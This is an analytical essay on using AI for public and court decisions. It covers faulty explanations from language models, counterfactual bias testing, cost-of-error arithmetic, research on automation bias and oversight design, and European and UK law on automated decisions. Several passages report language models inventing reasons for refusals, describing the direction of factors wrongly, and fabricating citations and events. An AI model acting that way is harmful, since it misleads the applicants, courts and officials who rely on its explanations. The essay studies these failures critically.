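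An agency might try to avoid the problem by basing the decision on a risk score and having a language model write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this arrangement by giving language models a breakdown of how each fact had changed a score and asking them to explain the outcome. The two small models it tested got the direction of a fact's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. Of the errors about direction, 86% presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. When nothing in the material seemed to support a refusal, the models made up a reason. In one set of German credit data, having no current account improved an applicant's score, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its explanation might open an account and make her next score worse.

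The quality of the reasons may also depend on who receives them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a fixed decision, asked them only to justify it, and found that the quality of the justifications varied between demographic groups.

### People make up reasons too

People don't always give the real reasons for their decisions either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether its position had mattered, almost all of them said no. A tired official could easily decide Ruth's case on her tone on the telephone and then write that the reason was shared finances.

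So it would be unfair to reject a language model merely because its reasons may be rationalisations. Questioning a person may not uncover the real cause either, as it didn't with the shoppers. But a tribunal can ask the official whether she read Ruth's letter about the flood, why she discounted it, and whether she would treat two brothers sharing a house the same way. Her answers may show that she missed evidence or misunderstood the law, even if they don't reveal what really caused her decision. She is also responsible for those answers and may have to defend them in the next case. Someone can ask a language model the same questions, but its answers will be more generated text, and nobody is responsible for them unless an official adopts them.

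A program's advantage is that the department can rerun Ruth's file without the trip to Portugal and see whether the decision changes. An official can't decide the case again as if she had never heard about the trip. Researchers can find a bias across a whole office by sending matched fictional files to many officials, but that doesn't show why one official decided a particular case as she did.

### Changing one fact

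Lena, who is 23, applies for a phone contract. She moved house four months ago, and her record shows one late electricity bill. The company estimates her probability of missing payments with the same kind of formula as the reconviction score described earlier. z starts at −2.5, and the formula adds 0.5 for being under 25, 0.6 for moving in the past year and 0.9 for a late bill. Lena's z is −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%. The company refuses anyone at 20% or above.

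| What the tester changes | Estimated probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | Refused |
| Lena is 30 | 27% | Refused |
| She hasn't moved recently | 25% | Refused |
| She has no late bill | 19.8% | Accepted |
| She is 30 and hasn't moved recently | 17% | Accepted |

The late bill is the only fact that changes the result by itself. If it belonged to the previous tenant, Lena can prove this and get her contract. But the last row shows that the company would also have accepted a 30-year-old with a settled address and the same late bill, which changing one fact at a time would miss. If Lena thinks it is wrong to count her age against her, she needs to know this too. Partly for this reason, Mayne and colleagues allowed their paired cases to differ in up to two facts. They took the cases from real records to avoid implausible combinations.

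Testing a language model takes repeated runs, because its answer can vary even when the input stays the same. Suppose a model refuses Lena in 70 runs out of 100, and every refusal letter gives the late bill as the reason. The tester then changes only her name, to one more common in another ethnic group, and the model refuses her in 40 out of another 100. With this many runs, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 points only one time in 20. The gap here is 30 points, so the name is almost certainly affecting the decision, even though none of the letters mention it.

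The test can show which facts changed an outcome, but someone still has to decide whether those facts should count. Lena can't run the test herself because the company has the system. A court or regulator could order a rerun, but only if the company had kept her file, its instructions to the model and the exact version it used. If an outside supplier had withdrawn that version before her appeal, the company could test only its replacement, which might treat her differently.

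## Cost, error and whether human checking is real

A right to challenge a decision becomes less useful the longer it takes to exercise. CK was still in court over her phone contract years after her first win. Machines could answer people like her within minutes and at almost no cost, but some answers would be wrong, and someone would have to catch them.

### What delay does to people

The median small claim that reached trial in the county courts of England and Wales between April and June 2026 took 41 weeks to get there, and the median larger claim took 55.9 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). An injured person who waits a year for compensation may also wait a year for the treatment it would pay for. A plumber owed £3,000 may have to borrow to pay his suppliers, and winning later doesn't undo the months of worry.

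Many people never get a decision. The judge Lord Briggs reviewed the civil courts in 2016 and concluded that their main weakness was poor access for people with small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums involved, and a claimant who lost might have to pay the other side's costs. For these people, the alternative to a machine's decision is to drop the claim. Suppose 100 people each have a good claim for £800, and 60 give up because of the cost and the wait. A court that made no mistakes would give the remaining 40 what they were owed, while a free machine that decided all 100 claims and got eight wrong would do so for 92.

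AI has already removed part of the barrier for claimants. Briggs (2026) said in his Oxford speech *AI and Civil Justice* that anyone with reasonable computer skills can now describe a grievance to a free AI tool and get back a passable statement of claim. The tool may take seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read the claim and respond. He predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people without lawyers. The civil courts lost their annual surplus of about £100 million in the pandemic, and he doubted that taxpayers would fund many more civil judges while the criminal courts have a large backlog. He also ruled out raising court fees to keep people away. So the courts would have to use AI themselves, and he didn't think that using it for summaries and legal research would save enough time.

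Lord Sales, the Supreme Court's deputy president, made a similar argument in November 2026. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reported his view that the wave of claims had already begun and that the courts might have to use AI to deal with it. He suggested some form of automated decision for low-value civil disputes, particularly if both sides agree. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales* that he also raised the possibility of an AI making the first decision in planning, regulatory or welfare cases, subject to review by a human court.

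Claims are rising. The county courts received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since the current figures began in 2009. But the Ministry of Justice attributed the increase mainly to claims over parking on private land, and parking firms were issuing claims in bulk long before they had language models. In the employment tribunals, new single claims rose by 28% to roughly 14,000 in the same quarter, while the tribunals closed only about 6,100. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) noted that the statistics don't measure AI's contribution. Judge Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, said judges suspected AI was making claims more complex, but he called this view anecdotal.

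It isn't clear that AI makes each claim slower to handle, either. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reported that Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee many judges found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest. But employment tribunal guidance from the same month says some AI-generated submissions are too long or unfocused. Briggs's prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much of the rise is due to AI.

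### Putting a price on a decision

To compare a slow human decision with a quick machine one, we need to count the waiting and the mistakes as well as the salaries. A simple formula for the average cost of a decision is:

cost = c + d·w + e·h·(1 − a·s)

- c is the cost of processing the case.
- d is the delay in months, and w is what each month costs the person waiting.
- e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and h is the harm done by a wrong decision that nobody corrects.
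- a is the share of wronged people who appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose a human decision costs £200, takes 12 months, with each month of delay costing £20, and is wrong 5% of the time. A machine's decision costs £2, is immediate and is wrong 8% of the time. In both cases, 20% of the people who get a wrong decision appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, so appeals correct 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the errors and leave 84% uncorrected.

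H: 200 + 12 × 20 + 0.05 × 0.84 × h = 440 + 0.042h

Machine: 2 + 0.08 × 0.84 × h = 2 + 0.0672h

The two are equal when 438 = 0.0252h, which gives an h of about £17,400.

| Harm from an uncorrected error | Human decision | Machine decision |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £482 | £69 |
| £10,000 | £860 | £674 |
| £17,400 | £1,171 | £1,171 |
| £50,000 | £2,540 | £3,362 |

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows what an agency would need to find out. More than half of the machine's £438 advantage comes from the 12-month delay, and human decisions don't have to take that long. If extra staff allowed people to decide cases at once for the same £200, the break-even point would fall to about £7,900. Governments can pay to reduce some of the delay. Storey reported in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* that the budget for courts and tribunals would rise from £2.538 billion to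 £2.785 billion in 2026/27.

Machines should also be compared with people as they actually work. Briggs cited research showing that judges in Brazil, which has a backlog of about 80 million cases, make an average of nine decisions per working day. That is less than an hour for each, so it would be misleading to compare a Brazilian court's AI with a judge who spends a whole morning on every file. If the machine's error rate were no higher than the judge's, using it would save money without adding to the harm from errors, however serious each error was.

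The formula makes error-prone systems look better than they are because it leaves out the cost of hearing appeals and counts a successful appeal as undoing all the harm. Someone who wins after a year may already have lost their flat.

### Wrong decisions that nobody appeals

An appeal system can leave most wrong decisions in place even if 80% of the wronged people who appeal win. In the example, 80 of every 1,000 machine decisions are wrong. Sixteen of the people affected appeal and about 13 win, so about 67 wrong decisions stand. A minister who saw only the success rate would think the system was working well.

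KFF, an American health policy organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. In 2023 the insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

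Court defendants often don't respond either. Law Gazette (2026) reported that 94% of the 368,000 county court judgments between April and June were default judgments, which a claimant usually gets because the defendant didn't reply in time. Some of those defendants had no defence, but others may have moved house and never seen the letter. If an agency automated decisions against people who tend to stay silent, it would get few complaints even if the decisions were wrong.

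The appeal rate also depends on choices the agency makes, such as whether the letter gives reasons and a phone number. If only 5% of people wronged by the machine appealed, while 20% still appealed against human errors, the break-even point would fall from £17,400 to about £12,600. If the agency made appeals so easy that 60% of people wronged by the machine appealed, the machine would leave slightly fewer uncorrected errors than the human, despite making more at first. An agency could therefore make up for a less accurate system with easier appeals, provided it paid for enough people to hear the extra cases.

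### Harms without a price

Some harms can't be expressed as a value of h. When British officials compare road schemes, they value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. That is a reasonable way to compare small risks spread across many unknown people, but a hospital can't use it to decide what saving would justify switching off the wrong patient's ventilator. No payment can give back the years a child spent apart from her parents or a prisoner spent in jail. Entering a very large number for h wouldn't help, because the savings from enough decisions could outweigh any number. Before doing any calculation, an agency should decide whether a machine may make such decisions.

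Briggs guessed that most taxpayers would draw a similar line. They might let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but they would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He called this a democratic question because taxpayers would have to pay for the judges.

An average also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Two systems could each be wrong 8% of the time, one making its mistakes at random and the other making almost all of them about disabled people, and the formula would give them the same cost. Losing £50 a week would hurt Ruth far more than it would hurt someone with savings. A fault in a program, like an undetected pattern of errors in a model, can affect every similar claimant, although the agency can correct all the cases together once it finds the fault.

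In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg reported a warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, that if courts buy and assess AI mainly to save money, they could subordinate the judiciary's constitutional role to managerial goals. A court that counted only cases closed per week would be doing this, because it would record the savings in c and d but never measure e.

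### The arithmetic of checking

Agencies often answer worries about machine errors by promising that a person will check the results. But Vos thought that a judge given 1,000 recommendations would "inevitably" approve them, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026).

If a reviewer needs three hours to read a file and reach an independent view, 1,000 files take 3,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. At two minutes each, they take about 33 hours. If the £200 in the example pays for three hours of a judge's time, a full check costs another £200 and brings back the wait, while a two-minute check costs about £2.20. Most of the saving therefore comes from skipping the full check.

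A quick check could still be worthwhile, because some things are easier to check than to produce, such as whether a cited case exists. In the example, the machine makes 80 errors per 1,000 decisions and a human makes 50, so a reviewer who corrected 30 of the machine's errors would bring the total down to the human's level. But if she also wrongly changed 30 of the 920 correct decisions, the total would be back at 80.

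Meaningful human review needs a person with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, though the law has its own tests of human involvement. Even people who have all four can miss obvious errors. Storey described a police report that helped to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. The report referred to an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* describes two court cases, one in England and one in Ontario, in which lawyers submitted fabricated citations or quotations. A few minutes with a fixture list or a legal database would have exposed any of these errors. Such cases don't show how often checking fails, because the errors that people catch rarely make the news.

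### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Participants in the Netherlands made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

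In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer who behaves this way might correct half of the machine's errors against one group but only a quarter of those against another, making the final decisions unfair even if the machine's errors were evenly spread.

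A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may wear off.

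Studies of doctors have found clearer signs that wrong advice does harm. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

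Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern when reviews last only two minutes.

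In a field experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a risk score in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) found that the score did not noticeably improve the accuracy of decisions about whether to require cash bail. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

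*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Many of the experiments used simple tasks and members of the public, so the results may not apply to judges. Still, they give reason to doubt that adding a person to an accurate system always makes it safer.

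More accurate machines may also make reviewers less careful. Sales warned, according to Actualno, that people are more tempted to accept a machine's answers when it is usually right, and that human reviewers could gradually come to approve them without checking. Reviewers don't always do this, though. Child-protection call screeners in Pennsylvania overrode many scores that were wrong because of a fault.

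### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argued that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is or when to override it, and explanations of its output don't reliably help.

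Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms can be worse than useless. They reassure the public about an algorithm that the agency perhaps shouldn't be using, and they let the agency and its supplier blame a front-line worker when something goes wrong. He would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

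Green's proposal would quickly expose a two-minute check as inadequate, because the agency would have to test whether its reviewers catch errors. It is less clear that the approval process would work well, since a legislature can approve a technical report without scrutiny as easily as a judge can approve a recommendation. The proposal has also had far less testing than the human checks Green criticises. His evidence comes largely from risk scores, which give a reviewer little to examine. A drafted decision with citations gives the reviewer more to check, but it can also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

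### Designs that may help

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's output can keep them from relying on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 online participants choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Those made to think first followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested deciding first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a first opinion were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, even when it was right. So deciding first may make people more independent without making them more accurate. It also brings back the three hours of work, so it best suits the few questions that need judgment, such as whether Ruth and Paul are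 a couple.

Another approach is to plant known errors among the cases and see whether reviewers notice them. Airports do something similar when they add images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real bags. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that volunteers looking for tools in pictures of cluttered bags missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A person who reviews a very accurate machine faces the same difficulty, which is why planted errors might be needed. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people find the rare ones.

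Planted errors also let an agency estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. If it hides 20 among 1,000 cases and reviewers find 12, they are catching about 60%. At that rate, they would find roughly 48 of the machine's 80 real errors and miss 32. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the agency must remove every planted error before it reaches a claimant.

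The agency could also pick cases at random and have someone decide them again from the beginning, without seeing the first result. American states already do this every month for food assistance, and federal staff recheck some of the sampled cases. Re-deciding 300 cases at three hours each would take 900 hours. If 8% were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 5% and 11%. That is a lot of work for a service with 1,000 cases, but the same 300 would be enough for a service with 100,000. For a standard or a discretion, the agency should have two people re-decide each case independently, because careful officials also disagree with each other, and that will account for some of their disagreement with the machine.

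Having a colleague redo a random sample of a reviewer's cases measures errors well, but it is less certain that this makes reviewers more careful. The nearest evidence is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. A reviewer who knows a colleague may redo any of her cases is in a similar position.

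### Keeping people who can check

All of these designs rely on the agency still employing people who can recognise a right answer. Lee's *Seven key insights* reports Birss as saying that AI is a poor and unsafe tool for answering a question when you couldn't recognise the correct answer yourself. Sales worries about where people will acquire that knowledge. Junior lawyers develop judgment by reading dozens of cases and having more experienced lawyers criticise their drafts in detail, and firms are beginning to give that work to AI. He thinks judges who stop researching and writing for themselves would lose their critical faculties too. Briggs also asked how well judges would keep up their skills if they mostly reviewed drafts.

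Early evidence suggests that using AI may leave people less able to check its work, though none of this evidence comes from courts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar tool. Those who had AI help averaged 50% in a test afterwards, against 67% for those who didn't, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

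Sales suggested training some lawyers, and perhaps judges, without AI for part of their education. He expected the profession to need fewer people but to spend much more on each. The formula should include that cost. If a service that makes 100,000 decisions a year kept 50 experts at £150,000 each, it would spend £7.5 million, or £75 per decision. This would raise the cost of a machine decision from £2 to £77 and lower the break-even point from £17,400 to about £14,400.

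## What human rights and data protection law require, and what consent can change

An agency can show that its system is cheap, accurate and well checked and still have no legal right to use it for a particular decision. In Europe, the agency has to ask whether a person really took the decision, whether the system counts as high-risk, and whether the decision belongs to a court. If the answers count against using the system, the agency may hope that people's consent will solve the problem.

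### Whether a person took the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions. As Vos quoted it in Sydney, it gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Losing a benefit clearly has legal effects, while being shown one advert instead of another usually matters too little for the right to apply.

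AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22 therefore doesn't stop a state from automating pension decisions if the legislature authorises it.

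The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by saying that somebody else makes the final decision. In case C-634/21, which the CJEU decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. But the lender wouldn't normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, nobody might have had to explain the score to OQ.

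The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. So how much of the decision is left to the machine doesn't depend on whether the agency calls its output "information". If an outside firm had calculated Lena's score and the phone company always refused people above its cut-off, the firm would probably have made an automated decision about her.

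The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove much by itself. Officials who follow 97 out of 100 recommendations may be approving them blindly, or the recommendations may be good. Planting errors and checking whether officials catch them would help distinguish the two. Courts have also examined whether human involvement was more than nominal in other settings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts, so Article 22 applied.

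The EU has not amended Article 22, although the European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, would have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have shared some of that concern. They negotiated over the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise had dropped the changes to Article 22's structure.

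The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't list Article 22 among the GDPR changes. The change to Article 22 could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament, which can start only once the Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

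### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions. It may rely on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, as long as it tells people about significant decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Vaswani and Leiu (2026), of the law firm Burges Salmon, note that the basis called "recognised legitimate interest" is excluded.

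The law still controls sensitive data more tightly, which could matter to Ruth. One of the signposts for a couple is a sexual relationship, and information about someone's sex life is sensitive. A department that used it in an automated decision would need either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that required or authorised the decision. It might try to avoid the restriction by using only the address and the car insurance, but it would still be drawing a conclusion about her private life.

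The British rules treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about what this means. As Vaswani and Leiu summarise the draft, the reviewer must:

- look at the decision before it takes effect;
- be able to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
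- take account of the relevant data.

This has to happen for every person, because re-deciding only a random sample would leave all the other decisions automated. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a file that takes three hours to review probably fails the test too, because she can't have considered much of the data.

An EU agency whose human reviewers turn out to be a formality may have broken a prohibition, so it has a reason to exaggerate what they do. A British agency in the same position can often admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. That is more honest, but it leaves the person affected to notice the mistake and ask for a human, and most people don't appeal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed.

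The British test could also change. Articles 22A to 22D let a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the ICO must prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to many systems that only help a human decide. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming those benefits. They also include helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people.

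The AI Act generally doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. A pension formula is therefore outside the Act, but it can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Use of the system | Article 22 of the GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program sets a pension and no official looks at it | Applies, so normally a law must authorise it | Probably not AI |
| A machine-learned score leads officials to stop a benefit almost every time | Probably applies, after SCHUFA | High-risk |
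| A language model drafts a judgment and the judge works through the whole file | Does not apply | High-risk |
| A language model transcribes a hearing | Does not apply | Usually not high-risk |

High-risk systems are legal. As Vos pointed out, Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee such systems effectively, but doesn't ban machines from advising judges. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and guard against automation bias. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

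Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify how long a review should take or what share of errors a reviewer must catch. An agency could train its staff, give them an override button and still give them 1,000 files to review by Friday. Ben Green's objection to oversight policies therefore applies to the Act too, unless regulators ask for evidence that the oversight works.

The Act also does not yet impose these duties. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved changes to simplify compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as benefits and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, legal protection has to come mainly from the GDPR and human rights law.

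### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It applies to criminal charges and to disputes about civil rights, which include many disputes about benefits. Vos believes an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He also thinks only legislation could remove the right to a human judicial decision in England, however Article 6 is interpreted.

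The case law of the European Court of Human Rights gives him some support. To assess independence, the court looks at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), it described a tribunal as composed of judges chosen on merit, who have technical competence and moral integrity. A language model has no term of office. Its supplier can retrain or withdraw it, and whoever controls its instructions can change how it decides. In Ruth's case, her opponent, the government, could control those instructions.

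In her 2025 report on AI in judicial systems, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, urged caution about adopting AI in courts. She wanted the judiciary, rather than the executive or technology companies, to lead decisions about it.

One argument against Vos is that Article 6 doesn't contain the word "human". The European Court interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, and it has defined a tribunal by its function of deciding questions under legal rules after a prescribed procedure. A machine has no career interests or relatives that could influence its decisions. A legislature could specify which version courts use, put judges in charge of it and let outsiders test it for bias. Article 6 also gives people the right to a hearing within a reasonable time, which human courts often struggle to provide.

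Those reforms would deal with much of the objection about control, but they wouldn't show that a machine has moral integrity. Defenders of using a machine would have to argue that the integrity requirement exists only to exclude corrupt or unsuitable people, and that it doesn't apply to a machine because a machine can't be either. The European Court has not yet decided the point, so "probably never" seems a fair description of the risk, but the law isn't settled.

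The effect of a human appeal depends on whether an administrative office or a court made the first decision. An administrative office needn't be a tribunal if people can take its decision to a court with full power to re-examine it, so Ruth's benefit office could let a machine decide first. But in *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the European Court insisted that ordinary courts meet Article 6 at first instance. It found a breach because a trial judge had earlier investigated the defendant, and the later appeal hadn't put that right. By analogy, a machine trial judge could breach Article 6 even if the losing side could appeal to a human.

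A South African judgment from July 2026, *FJL v TGO*, has come closest to deciding the matter. Two parents disagreed about moving their children from a private school to a cheaper public one. Three judges, hearing an urgent appeal, agreed that the children should stay where they were while the father sought permission to appeal further. Justice Ingrid Opperman then addressed the original judgment, written by an acting judge. That judgment had 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that didn't exist, according to an article by the law firm Webber Wentzel in ITWeb.

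Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. If a machine had really decided the case, she said, this would have breached section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent," she wrote. Since the appeal didn't depend on these remarks, later courts may treat them as guidance only. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

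They also leave open how much help a judge may accept. As a trainee, the lawyer who wrote the ITWeb article drafted an award for an arbitrator, who then substantially edited it. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had accepted that he would have an assistant and he had still exercised his own judgment. The ruling suggests that the test is who decided the issues, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A court can question an arbitrator about that, but an invented citation may be the only visible sign that a judge didn't do the work.

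Some courts have preferred a rule that is easier to enforce. In India, the Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy for its district courts forbids using AI to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, but allows approved tools for limited purposes under human supervision. Judges there don't have to decide how much AI influence on a finding is too much, but they also can't use AI to reach findings even if it would reliably improve them.

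### What would count as consent

People can give up some of their rights under Article 6. They do so when they agree to arbitration, and Vos sees no reason in principle why competent businesses shouldn't agree to a machine arbitrator. The European Court requires a waiver to be unequivocal, to have safeguards that match its importance, and not to conflict with an important public interest.

To make an informed choice, a claimant would need to know how often the AI system is wrong in cases like hers, whether its errors tend to favour one side, and what sorts of evidence it handles badly. She would also need to know whether she can appeal to a human and how long a judge would take instead. Much of this information doesn't exist yet. Vos told his Sydney audience that most countries have neither built dedicated language models for judging nor tested them for reliability and bias. Until they do,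 a claimant who agrees to an AI decision cannot give the "fully informed" consent he asks for.

Even a well-informed claimant may not be choosing freely. Suppose a judge would certainly award the plumber the £3,000 he is owed, but only in two years. If he has to borrow at 20% a year in the meantime, that award is worth 3,000/1.2², or about £2,080, to him today. He would be better off accepting any immediate machine award above that, even one he knew to be £900 too low. A creditor with savings earning 4% would do better to wait for the judge if the machine awarded less than about £2,770. The plumber's agreement would therefore be better evidence of his need to borrow than of his confidence in the machine.

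The European Court has rejected consent given under this sort of pressure. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), a prosecutor ordered a butcher to close his shop until the criminal case ended or he paid a settlement. The butcher paid, but the court held that he hadn't freely given up his right to a trial. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration or stop competing professionally. The court found that this wasn't a free choice, so her arbitration had to meet Article 6 standards.

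The state runs the courts, decides how many judges to pay for, and owes people a hearing within a reasonable time. If it fails to provide one, it shouldn't be able to use the delay to get people to give up a human judge, even though a two-year queue isn't a threat in the way that closing a shop is. The GDPR's preamble similarly advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation is a public authority.

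Banning the machine wouldn't help the plumber, though, because he would still wait two years for a human hearing. He needs one soon enough that he could reasonably choose it. A government could set a maximum wait, perhaps six months, and offer the machine only while the human court kept to that limit. This would remove some of the saving that made the machine attractive, but his choice would be much closer to a free one.

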